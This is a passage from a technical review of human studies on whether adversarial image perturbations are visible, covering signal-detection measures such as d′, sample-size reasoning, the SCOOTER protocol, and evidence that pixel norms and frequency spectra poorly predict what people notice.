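Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula assumes that every image, clean or altered, gives the observer some impression of having been altered, and that the observer says "altered" when this impression exceeds a personal cut-off. A stricter cut-off lowers both rates, but d′ stays the same because it measures the distance between the average impressions of altered and clean images, in standard deviations.

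Suppose two groups both detect 42% of the altered images:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 42% | 42% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 35% |
| z(detection rate) | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.64 | −0.39 |
| d′ | 1.44 | 0.18 |

Group A can tell the images apart fairly well but rarely reports that an image is altered. If the same people reported alterations more readily, so that both kinds of mistake were equally common, they would detect about 76% of the altered images and wrongly flag 24% of the clean ones. Group B is close to guessing. In a forced choice between two images, the expected share of correct answers is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d′/√2, which is about 85% for group A and 55% for group B.

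In the real study, participants detected fewer perturbations at the smaller budget (27.4%, down from 42%) and also raised more false alarms on clean images. Their sensitivity therefore fell by more than the drop in detection rate alone implies.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* also compares four attacks, all with a budget of 16. Ten participants each saw ten altered images from each attack. The researchers told them that exactly half of the 40 images were altered and asked for the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from the second and about 30% from each of the other two. Because participants had to pick half the images, these rates must average 50% however visible the perturbations are. The rates therefore rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would detect the perturbations.

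### Why a failure to find a difference is not enough

A result close to chance can occur because people saw nothing or because the test was too small to show what they saw. The study of altered faces describes the 35% at a budget of 4 as "statistically identical to random chance" and treats this as strong evidence for the first explanation, that people could not see the noise.

Suppose participants in a forced choice between two images choose correctly in 18 of 30 independent trials. This is not significantly above chance, since guessing alone would do at least as well about 18% of the time. But the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 41% to 77%, and at 77% people would be seeing the change, rather than guessing, on more than half of the trials. A non-significant result therefore doesn't prove that the change is invisible, and the fewer people are tested, the more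 likely the test is to miss a visible change.

To support a claim that a perturbation is invisible, researchers need to set a margin before they see the data. They might decide, for instance, that accuracy below 55% in a forced-choice test is close enough to guessing. They then need enough trials for the whole confidence interval to fall below 55%. Even if nobody can see the perturbation, they need about 620 independent trials for an 80% chance of getting that result.

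If nobody reports a perturbation in n independent trials, the true detection rate is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is because a detection rate of p gives no detections with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The upper bound is about 10% with 30 trials and about 1% with 300.

The bound assumes that the answers are independent. Three people judging the same ten images give 30 answers, but these provide much less information than answers from 30 people judging 30 different images, because one sharp-eyed person or one unusually smooth sky can affect many of them. The bound also applies only to how often people report perturbations under the conditions of the test. People who report a perturbation only when they are very sure may report none and still do better than chance when forced to choose.

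### SCOOTER

*Scooter* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) turns these principles into a ready-made procedure with free software. It is meant for "unrestricted" attacks, which recolour objects or redraw parts of a picture instead of keeping every pixel change small, so their designers cannot cite small pixel changes as evidence that the attacks are invisible. Fazlija and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that many papers did not assess image quality at all or relied on automatic scores. Papers that did ask people usually left out something important, such as attention checks or a calculation of the sample size.

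Participants join through Prolific, an online service that recruits people for studies. They take a short colour-vision test, read an explanation with examples, and then must pick the modified image in at least five of six pairs. In the main part, they rate 106 images one at a time on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty images are real, 50 come from the attack, and six are attention checks. Three of the checks are badly corrupted pictures, and the other three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two of the six checks is excluded.

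A later version of *SCOOTER* defines an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differ by no more than 0.2 points. To pass, an attack must succeed in two statistical tests, which rule out a larger difference in either direction. If a study is too small to rule this out, it has not shown that the attack is imperceptible.

Both the tolerance and the sample size come from the first three experiments, which had 74, 61 and 61 participants. The researchers drew 50 million random subsets of 50 people from each experiment and recalculated the average ratings. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04 points, so 50 participants seemed enough. These figures understate the uncertainty because any two subsets of 50 from a pool of 61 share most of their members. Correcting for the overlap raises the standard deviation to about 0.06 for the real images, which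 is still small compared with 0.2.

The tolerance is harder to justify because it is based on how much the ratings of real images varied between subsets, which does not show how large a difference would matter to a guard or a curator. An average can also hide rare failures. If one in 20 altered images were obviously altered and rated −2 instead of +0.9, while the rest looked real, the average would fall by only about 0.15 and the attack could pass.

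None of the six attacks came close to passing. The 346 participants gave 17,300 ratings of real images and 17,300 of altered ones.

| Attack | Method | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Image generator | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Image generator | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Image generator | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
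| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Participants gave real images the lowest ratings in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, where they also took longer. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that subtler alterations made people doubt the genuine photographs as well. A study that measured only the ratings of altered images would have missed this. Automatic scores did worse than human tests. A ranking that combined seven of them put NCF first, although people found its images the easiest to tell from real ones.

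The attacks targeted a model trained to withstand small perturbations, so they may have needed larger changes than usual to fool it. The experiments show that the attacks were visible under those conditions, but did not test perturbations with a small limit on pixel changes.

### Bird photographs at five strengths

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested small perturbation budgets on 330 people from Prolific. They resized 1,000 photographs of birds, five from each of 200 species, to 224 × 224 pixels. They then made altered versions with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255, using attacks on two ordinary image-recognition models.

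Participants first saw a clean image beside one with a budget of 8, and next another clean image beside one with a budget of 1, to show that the change might be hard to spot. They then judged whether each of 50 images was perturbed. These were ten photographs, each shown clean and at all four budgets, so the study collected about 3,300 judgements at each level.

People correctly identified more than 80% of the images with a budget of 8 and most of those with a budget of 4, but did poorly at budgets of 1 and 2. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that attacks with a budget of 8 may be too easy to notice to count as fully successful.

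The rise in detection from the smallest budget to the largest is strong evidence that people saw the larger perturbations. Each participant judged all the levels mixed together, so a general tendency to say "perturbed" would have affected every level equally. The exact rates are harder to interpret because four-fifths of the images were altered, which may have encouraged people to say "perturbed". The paper plots the false-alarm rate beside the detection rates but does not combine them into d′. A detection rate of 80% would mean a d′ of about 2.1 with 10% false alarms, but only 1.4 with 30%.

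Participants also saw every photograph in all five versions, so someone who remembered the clean version of a photograph could compare it with a grainier one. This puts the design between a test of single images and a comparison with the original. A guard who sees each picture once could not make that comparison and would probably detect fewer perturbations.

### Comparing with noise of the same size

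If people detect a perturbation, they may be noticing the attack's particular pattern, or they might notice any change of that size. Researchers can add random noise of equal norm to the same photographs and test both versions to find out which.

A protocol from July 2026 includes this control. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied large, obvious perturbations that leave a model's correct answer unchanged but make the picture unrecognisable to people. For each altered image, his program draws random noise, scales it to the same 2-norm as the perturbation and adds it to the original. Participants name the object in each picture or choose "cannot tell". Nobody sees the same photograph at two strengths, which avoids the memory problem in the bird study. Clean images serve as attention checks.

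The human results so far come from a pilot with five people and 260 judgements. At a 2-norm of 5, which corresponds to a typical change of about 23 brightness steps in these 32 × 32 images, people recognised 63% of the images with the attack's pattern and 50% of those with random noise. With only 19 judgements of the attack's images at that level, the difference could easily be due to chance, and Borji treats the pilot as too small to separate the two conditions. The pilot also measured recognition, so a study of visibility would need to keep the random-noise control but ask people whether the image looks altered.

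Random noise of the same size as a perturbation usually has a different spectrum. A mirror image of the perturbation is a closer control because it has the same norms and, apart from the mirroring, the same magnitude spectrum. However, the mirrored pattern no longer lines up with the edges and textures in the photograph.

### Influence on people's choices

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial examples can mislead people. In a dimly lit room, 38 people sat 61 cm from a screen that showed each photograph for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns to interrupt visual processing. They then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes when the perturbation pushed a group of models towards the wrong answer than when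 the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down. In another condition, neither answer was right, and more than half the time people chose the one the perturbation favoured.

This is good evidence that some perturbations carry information that people respond to, since a general loss of image quality would not favour one wrong answer over another. But Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made the changes large enough to notice, so the experiment did not test invisible perturbations. The perturbation budget was 32 in the main conditions and 40 when neither answer was right.

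*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and let people look for as long as they liked. In three online experiments with nearly 400 participants each, people saw two altered copies of one photograph and chose the copy that looked more like, for example, a cat. In one experiment, the photograph did not show the object named in the question, and the two perturbations pushed models towards different wrong answers.

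Even the smallest budget tested, 2/255, shifted people's choices. In the experiment with two wrong answers, people chose the copy that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. An accuracy of 52% corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.07. A study with 30 participants would probably have missed the effect and might have reported that people could not tell the images apart.

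Being influenced by a perturbation is different from noticing it. In the experiments, participants chose which picture looked more like a cat. The results do not establish whether participants noticed the change at a budget of 2, so they do not prove that a perturbation can influence people without being noticed. They do show that the two copies were at least slightly distinguishable, because participants chose between them better than chance. A perturbation can therefore pass as ordinary noise, or perhaps go unnoticed, and still have a small effect on a forced choice.

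One of these experiments compared each perturbation with its left-right mirror image. In a separate check, people judged images with the original perturbation to be more distorted than images with the mirrored one, even though the two perturbations had equal norms. Visibility therefore depends on how a perturbation fits the photograph as well as on its size. Veerabadran and colleagues report evidence that this extra distortion did not explain people's choices.

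### Cost, carelessness and the choice of images

Human tests cost more than running a formula, but they are affordable for a single claim. Fazlija and colleagues estimate about £215 per attack, including payments to people who fail the checks. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 2,966 images for about $4.90. It correctly flagged 89% to 95% of the altered images from four of the attacks, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to detect. An AI model may be useful for rejecting obviously visible attacks before paying participants, but not for confirming that an attack is invisible. Only automatic scores are fast enough for the repeated comparisons inside an attack's search.

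Online workers may answer carelessly. In the first SCOOTER experiment, only 74 of 128 recruits completed the study and passed every check, and some of those who failed the colour-vision test appeared to be inattentive rather than colour-blind. Careless answers move all rates towards chance, which makes perturbations look less visible than they are. If people have a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, replacing a fifth of their answers with coin flips lowers d′ from about 2.1 to 1.6. Checks with obvious answers are therefore especially important when a study is meant to show that perturbations are invisible. Veerabadran and colleagues ended the task early for people who failed too many such checks and excluded their data.

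Researchers cannot control the screens of people who take part from home. SCOOTER excludes phones and asks participants to set their screens to full brightness, but viewing distance and resolution still vary. A laboratory can fix these conditions, but the study will have fewer participants and its result will cover only one screen at one distance. For a perturbation meant to go online, a varied set of home screens may be more realistic. Researchers should report the setting they used and limit their claims to similar conditions. If a real viewer could zoom in, participants should be able to do so too.

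Results may also depend on the images and answer options. Earlier studies had reported that people could often guess how networks would label adversarial images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) tested this in five experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that agreement between people and networks depended on the selection of images, the possible answers, the attack and the model's training data. When they controlled for these factors, agreement dropped to near chance. They studied labels, but the same problem affects tests of visibility. At a budget of 8, participants identified 27.4% of the altered images in the study of vision-language models and over 80% in the bird study. The attacks, photographs and procedures all differed, so neither figure is a general detection rate for that budget.

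Using more images helps if they resemble the images the claim is about. A thousand bird photographs give a better estimate for bird photographs than ten would, but they do not represent street scenes or medical scans. Researchers can also account for differences between images in the statistical analysis and report results for each image, so that a low average detection rate does not hide a photograph in which everyone spots the change.

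## Does a small pixel change mean an invisible one?

Researchers who cite a norm as evidence that a perturbation is invisible may be claiming that the norm matches human vision, so that perturbations of equal size are about equally easy to see. Or they may be claiming only that perturbations within the usual size limit are too small for anyone to see. The second claim could be true even if no norm matched human vision, so the two claims need separate tests.

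In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27 widely cited ones that used pixel norms in their attacks. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. Sen and colleagues then tested with people whether norms match human perception.

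### Turning up a change until people notice it

The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, with ten perturbation patterns for each. Two patterns came from the standard attacks FGSM, which takes one step, and PGD, which takes many smaller steps. The other eight changed a chosen set of colour values by equal amounts. The set contained one value, 288 values, 30,603 values (a box of 101 × 101 pixels in all three colours) or all 268,203. Values below 128 went up and the rest went down, so all stayed within the permitted range.

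The 68 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, started each trial with the unaltered photograph. They pressed an arrow key to strengthen the pattern step by step and submitted the picture when it first looked different. They could step back to the original, or give up if they saw no difference at 128 levels. In four of the 34 trials, nothing changed until step 20, when heavy noise appeared. The researchers kept only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of 20 in all four of these trials.

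| Photograph | Pattern | Values changed | Median level when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | FGSM attack | nearly all | about 4 |
| Panda | 101 × 101 box | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | Whole image | 268,203 | 9.5 |
| Panda | Scattered pixels, all three colours | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | Scattered red values | 288 | 57.5 |
| Cat | 101 × 101 box | 30,603 | 12 |
| Cat | 8 × 12 box | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
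| Cat | Scattered red values | 288 | 62 |

When only one red value changed, people gave up about half the time.

### One comparison that rules out every norm

The norms in common use belong to a family. For any positive p, the p-norm is (Σ abs(δᵢ)^p)^(1/p), which gives the 1-norm and the 2-norm and approaches the ∞-norm as p grows. If a pattern changes s values by a levels each, its p-norm is

a × s^(1/p)

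Two patterns with the same a that change the same number of values therefore have equal norms for every p. If any of these norms determined what people notice, both patterns would become noticeable at the same a.

The threshold for seeing a change depended on which values were changed. In the cat picture, changes to 288 red values had to reach a median of 62 levels to be visible when the values were scattered, but only 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. If the true thresholds were the same, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. Similarly, in the panda picture, scattered changes to 288 red values had to reach 57.5 levels, but 31 levels were enough when the 288 values were all three colours of 96 pixels.

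A perturbation can also become harder to see when more values are changed by the same amount, even though its norm never decreases. On the panda, people noticed the change to the 101 × 101 box at 6 levels, but noticed the change to the whole image only at 9.5. A change to the whole image has no edge within the picture, and Sen and colleagues suggest that the panda's black-and-white fur made the edge of the box stand out.

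All participants saw the trials in the same order, so practice may have affected some of the medians, but it is unlikely to explain gaps of this size. The comparisons don't rule out a weighted norm, which would count a change near the eyes more heavily than the same change in the background. Attacks with a separate limit for each pixel already use a similar idea.

### Why the 3-norm came closest

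The 1-norm is not even a useful approximation of how visible a change is. On the panda image, the FGSM pattern became just noticeable at a median 1-norm of 1,068,581, and the scattered three-colour pixels at 8,928 (288 values times 31 levels). The 1-norms of two equally noticeable changes therefore differed by a factor of about 120. On the macaw image, the median 2-norm at which a change became just noticeable was about 1,049 for PGD and 4,402 for the change to the whole image.

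The two boxes on the cat show why a norm between 2 and ∞ does better. The larger box contains 106 times as many values as the smaller one, but its threshold is only about a third as high.

| Norm | 8 × 12 box at 35 levels | 101 × 101 box at 12 levels | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
| 2-norm | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| 3-norm | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| ∞-norm | 35 | 12 | 2.9 |

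The number of changed values only weakly affects how people respond to a perturbation. The 3-norm comes closest to matching this, while the 1-norm gives that number far too much weight and the ∞-norm gives it none.

A possible reason comes from models of vision. In Daly's predictor, a local channel where the difference is d misses the change with probability e^(−d^3.5), independently of the others, so the chance that all of them miss it is e^(−Σ d^3.5). Detection depends on a sum of differences raised to the power 3.5, and a 3.5-norm on pixels uses the same kind of sum. But the pixel norm treats every pixel as equally sensitive, and the cat's eyes show that this is wrong.

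To compare measures with different units, Sen and colleagues divided each just-noticeable distance by the size of the original image in the same measure, then checked how widely the results varied. The results varied least for the 3-norm. The published version, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), uses a simpler score. For each photograph, the score is the largest median distance among the ten patterns divided by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1. It excludes trials in which people gave up.

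| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
| 2-norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| ∞-norm | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features (2-norm) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

By this score, the 3-norm is closest on the macaw and cat images, and the ∞-norm is closest on the panda image. Even in the best result, one just-noticeable change was eleven times as large as another.

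SSIM does a little worse than the 2-norm here, though its raw scores make the gap look much larger. For small perturbations, 1 − SSIM grows with the square of the change, so doubling a perturbation roughly quadruples 1 − SSIM. Taking square roots makes the scores comparable with those of a norm and gives about 167, 239 and 109.

The result for network features also needs careful interpretation, because the features came from the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the image-recognition network that the two attacks targeted. On the macaw image, the median feature distance when people noticed the change was 13.6 for PGD and only 1.8 for scattered red values. An attack designed to disturb a network naturally disturbs its features before people notice much. This is good evidence against judging an attack by the features of the network it targets. The study did not test LPIPS, which differs in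 using several layers and weights fitted to human judgements.

### Thumbnails and faces

Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter had already questioned norms in 2018, in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. According to Sen and colleagues, they showed that people may put two altered images into different categories even when both are equally far from the original in the 0-norm, 2-norm or ∞-norm. The images were handwritten digits and the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. Two changes of the same size in a norm therefore do not always preserve the content equally well. But a person may notice a change long before it alters what the picture seems to show, and the later experiment was designed to test for this.

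*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) gives weaker evidence than its headline suggests. Its survey compared four attacks that repeatedly query a face-recognition system. For each attack, 110 workers judged ten faces each, some altered and some not, after seeing an example with an obvious perturbation. Eleven workers judged each face, and their majority vote counted as the answer. The study limits the 2-norm of the perturbation, so a limit of 16 does not mean 16 levels per pixel.

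| Attack, limit of 16 | Average 2-norm actually used | Correct majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 4.4 | 55% |
| Bandits | 5.8 | 60% |
| NES | 5.4 | 64% |
| Square | 11.6 | 95% |

Accuracy ranged from near chance to almost perfect at the same limit. But Square always uses the whole limit, while the other attacks stop as soon as they succeed, so its perturbations were about twice as large. Accuracy was similar for the three attacks with similar 2-norms. The survey therefore shows that a limit is a poor guide to visibility when attacks use different shares of it, but it provides much less evidence about the norm itself.

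Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues also criticise the 2-norm because human accuracy did not rise linearly with it. But psychometric curves are usually S-shaped, so we should expect even a perfect measure of visibility to have a curved relationship with accuracy. Majority voting makes the curve steeper. If eleven people each independently answered correctly 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 75% of the time.

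Their comparison of scores is more useful. A dissimilarity score based on SSIM rose almost in proportion to the average 2-norm, so reporting both added little information. They also noticed that perturbations seemed easier to see on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin. This fits the evidence on masking, since smooth skin has little texture to hide noise.

### What a budget of 8 contains

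A change within the common budget of 8/255 can be visible. In the panda image, the 101 × 101 box became just noticeable at a median of 6 levels.

People also noticed the pattern of a real attack, FGSM, on the panda at about 4 levels, so the problem is not limited to patterns like the box, which an attacker might never use. Sen and colleagues conclude that someone inspecting the image would probably catch FGSM perturbations of 4 to 8 levels. That conclusion is too strong for an inspector who has no original, because the participants could return to the clean photograph and knew that something would change. But when the original is available, a budget of 8 levels does not guarantee invisibility, even for the kind of pattern attacks produce.

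Smaller budgets pass this test. The perturbation in the famous panda picture changed pixel values by about one level, roughly a quarter of what participants needed to notice the same kind of pattern on a panda. The caption's description, "imperceptibly small", is therefore probably right.

A budget of 4 is harder to judge. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* calls noise at this budget "indeed imperceptible" and notes that earlier tools for protecting pictures from image generators used budgets of about 25 and 32. Four is clearly an improvement, but people in Redgrave and Czajka's bird study identified most images altered at that strength.

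No single budget would suit every photograph, since people noticed the large box at 6 levels on the panda but only at 12 on the cat. Sen and colleagues had allowed for this by giving each photograph its own threshold, a more generous assumption than the fixed budgets in most papers, but the norms still failed.

Some recent papers are more careful about calling small changes invisible. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing software that detects AI-generated pictures, uses budgets of 8, 16 and 32 and declines to call any of them imperceptible. Its mean LPIPS rises from 0.09 at the smallest budget to 0.40 at the largest. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean LPIPS of 0.067 at a budget of 8 and compares it with two harmless edits. Saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG gives 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gives 0.074. The paper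 describes the perturbation as small but visible in a minority of images on close inspection. However, the crop is a lenient benchmark because it shifts detail slightly, which people can easily overlook even when it raises the score.

### Equal budgets, unequal visibility

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, published in February 2026, reports a yes/no test of its attack on vision-language models. Participants missed most of the altered images even at a budget of 16. On its own, this result seems to support larger budgets, but the paper also reports how often people recognised the clean images, so we can compute d′.

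| | Budget 16 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images called clean | 98% | 93.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 6.9% |
| Detection rate | 42% | 27.4% |
| d′ | 1.85 | 0.88 |
| Expected score in a forced choice | about 90% | about 73% |

The participants could tell the images apart fairly well at a budget of 16, but they missed more than half of the altered ones because they rarely called any image altered. If they had been less cautious, so that misses and false alarms were equally common, the same d′ would mean catching about 82% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 67% at a budget of 8. The estimate for 16 depends on a very low false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure precisely, but doubling that rate to 4% would still leave d′ at about 1.55.

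So "58% pass" fairly describes the results for these cautious observers, and a real moderator who rarely sees an altered image might be just as cautious. But the figure does not support the paper's claim that such perturbations are imperceptible to humans, because people did clearly better than guessing even at a budget of 8.

The same paper compares four attacks, all with a budget of 16, which helps show whether equal budgets mean equal visibility. Each participant had to pick half the images, so the rates at which they picked each attack's images can be used to rank the attacks but are not detection rates.

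| Attack | Average change per value | Root-mean-square change | Picked as altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | about 14 levels | about 15 levels | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | about 15 levels | about 15 levels | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | about 10 levels | about 11 levels | 32% |
| M-Attack | about 8 levels | about 9 levels | 30% |

Part of the gap between 30% and 84% comes from size, since the two least noticeable attacks also made smaller changes on average. The arrangement of the changes must also have mattered, because people picked AnyAttack far more often than SSA-CWA even though AnyAttack's changes were slightly smaller by both the 1-norm and the 2-norm. People also picked M-Attack-V2 and M-Attack about equally often, although M-Attack-V2's changes were more than a fifth larger by either norm.

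Another comparison at a single budget comes from November 2026. Jin, Li and Sun (2026), in *VEILLENS*, tested ways to prevent AI models from working out where a photograph was taken. Two of the older methods they used for comparison, GeoShield and MM-PGD, add adversarial perturbations with the same limit of 8/255. On 100 street photographs, the results were far apart:

| | GeoShield | MM-PGD |
|---|---|---|
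| LPIPS (lower is closer) | 0.273 | 0.035 |
| PSNR (higher is closer) | 34.2 dB | 45.5 dB |
| Pixels changed | 99.3% | 61.3% |

Jin and colleagues put the LPIPS gap at 7.7-fold and attribute it to the share of pixels changed, but that explains only a small part of it. If both methods had changed their pixels equally strongly, the difference in coverage would account for about 2 of the 11 decibels between them in PSNR. The PSNR figures correspond to typical changes of about 5 levels for GeoShield and 1.4 for MM-PGD, so MM-PGD must also have changed the affected pixels much less.

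This comparison shows that we can infer little from a budget about how much of it an attack uses. It does not show that people see one perturbation 7.7 times as well as the other, because LPIPS is not a human judgement and nobody asked viewers to compare the two methods. The paper's 25 participants judged only pictures edited by VEILLENS. PSNR, which is the 2-norm on another scale, separated the two methods clearly, so the comparison is not evidence against norms in general.

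### Are norms still good for comparing defences?

Many researchers would accept most of this but say they use norms for a different purpose. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the ∞-norm a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". It acknowledged that people also respond to the number of changed pixels, but said the choice of norm mattered little in practice. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow justified the ∞-norm more specifically, arguing that norms are convenient to program and to study mathematically, and that some are better than others at marking out a region where the correct label stays the same.

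A comparison of defences should test every model against the same set of perturbations, and no perturbation in the set should change the right answer. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether people can see the perturbations.

Goodfellow compared 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One 7 and one 9 are only 3.21 apart in the 2-norm. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.25 would leave it readable but put it 7 away from the original in the 2-norm. A 2-norm limit large enough to include this noisy 7 would also include the 9, and a defence could lose points for correctly calling it a 9. In the ∞-norm, the noisy 7 is 0.25 away and the 9 is 0.996 away, so a limit of 0.25 includes the noisy 7 but excludes the 9. Goodfellow warns that this example suits the ∞-norm and that the 0-norm and 1-norm can do better in others.

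The reply therefore holds for rankings under a suitable norm and budget, but a high rank doesn't show that a defence can handle changes outside the budget. When Sen and colleagues changed the 8 × 12 box in the cat picture by 20 levels or more, Inception V3 labelled the cat a lynx, but people didn't notice the change until it reached 35 levels. A defence could withstand every perturbation within a budget of 8 and still fail on pictures changed by between 20 and 35 levels, which a human inspector would also miss. Sen and colleagues consider invisible changes outside the budget the more dangerous kind of error. The opposite error is to include visible changes in the budget, which wastes a defender's effort on attacks that an inspector would catch, but only if somebody inspects the images.

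Perturbation sizes are also hard to compare across norms, because a 2-norm of 2 and an ∞-norm of 16/255 have no common scale of visibility. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) used human judgments to set a limit for each norm before comparing models. Six election-security experts looked at examples of each type of attack at several strengths and chose by majority vote a level they considered imperceptible: 16/255 for the ∞-norm, 2 for the 2-norm and 20 for the 1-norm. Setting each limit separately is sensible, since no formula converts one norm into another while keeping visibility constant. But a vote among six people does not give a detection rate, and participants in the February 2026 study had a d′ of 1.85 at the same ∞-norm limit of 16/255. The pictures were different, so the experts may have been right about theirs, but the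 limit needs a new test before it is applied to photographs.

Norms are least suitable for comparing how noticeable different attacks are. AnyAttack and SSA-CWA had the same budget and nearly the same 1-norm and 2-norm, but people found one much easier to pick out than the other. To compare such attacks fairly, researchers could adjust them to the same success rate, show people both sets of images along with clean ones, and report d′ for each attack.

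## What a spectrum does and does not say about visibility

Norms do not measure how the changes in a perturbation are arranged. A spectrum describes part of that arrangement, but researchers draw two inferences about visibility from it that are sometimes right and not reliable. Some infer that fine perturbations are invisible and coarse ones visible. Others treat any mark in a spectrum as a visible flaw, although viewers see only the picture.

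### Coarse perturbations at a budget of 16

Papers often remark in passing that fine patterns are invisible. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021), Zhang, Benz and colleagues studied universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on most photographs. They made one without the coarsest waves, those that repeat fewer than 30 times across and down the picture, and called it "less visible to the human eye". It still fooled one well-known model on 90.1% of photographs, compared with 94.4% for the unfiltered pattern. But they did not test either pattern on viewers, and filtering removes energy, so the filtered pattern may have looked fainter because it was weaker.

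Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) provide better evidence in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. They described each perturbation of a 299 × 299 pixel photograph as a sum of cosine patterns, with 299 × 299 components per colour, and used a mask to set some of the components to zero. One type of mask kept only the coarsest 32 × 32, 64 × 64, 128 × 128 or 256 × 256 components, and others kept the same number of fine, middle or randomly chosen ones.

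Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to test defended models from the 2017 competition, which turned out to be about as vulnerable to coarse perturbations as undefended models. They also noticed that, at a budget of 16, perturbations with 128 × 128 components or fewer were "indeed perceptible", while unrestricted ones were not. The content of the images, such as a standing woman, stayed recognisable.

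The coarse perturbations were probably easier to see because of their arrangement. Greater strength is an unlikely explanation, because removing frequency components can only lower a perturbation's 2-norm, and a one-step attack without a mask already changes nearly every value by the full 16 levels. If arrangement is the cause, these perturbations are another example of a visible change within a common budget.

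However, Sharma and colleagues judged visibility by eye, without a human study. They called unrestricted perturbations imperceptible at a budget of 32, which is hard to believe, since participants in the 2026 test of attacks on vision-language models could tell altered images from clean ones fairly well at 16. The claim that coarse perturbations were easier to see than unrestricted ones is still plausible.

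### Why fine does not always mean invisible

How fine a pattern looks depends on the screen and the viewing distance. The table shows the finest wave that each mask allows along a row of pixels, first at 60 pixels per degree of the visual field and then with the picture enlarged four times.

| Components kept | Share of all components | Length of finest wave | Cycles per degree, original size | Cycles per degree, enlarged |
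|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1.1% | 19 pixels | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 64 × 64 | 4.6% | 9.5 pixels | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 128 × 128 | 18.3% | 4.7 pixels | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| 256 × 256 | 73.3% | 2.3 pixels | 25.6 | 6.4 |
| All | 100% | 2 pixels | 29.9 | 7.5 |

People are most sensitive to patterns of around 4 cycles per degree. At the original size, the 64 × 64 mask limits the perturbation to frequencies at or below 6.3 cycles per degree in each direction, a range that includes this peak. Noise spread evenly across all frequencies would have only 4.6% of its energy in that range, and much of the rest would be too fine to see easily. This difference probably explains why the coarse perturbations stood out.

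If a viewer enlarges the picture, the finest stripes fall to 7.5 cycles per degree, which people see well, while the 32 × 32 mask leaves only waves of 0.8 cycles per degree or less, which are harder to see. That viewer could therefore rank the same perturbations differently from someone who sees them at normal size.

Texture also hides fine noise that would be visible in a smooth area, and a magnitude spectrum does not show which kind of area the noise is in.

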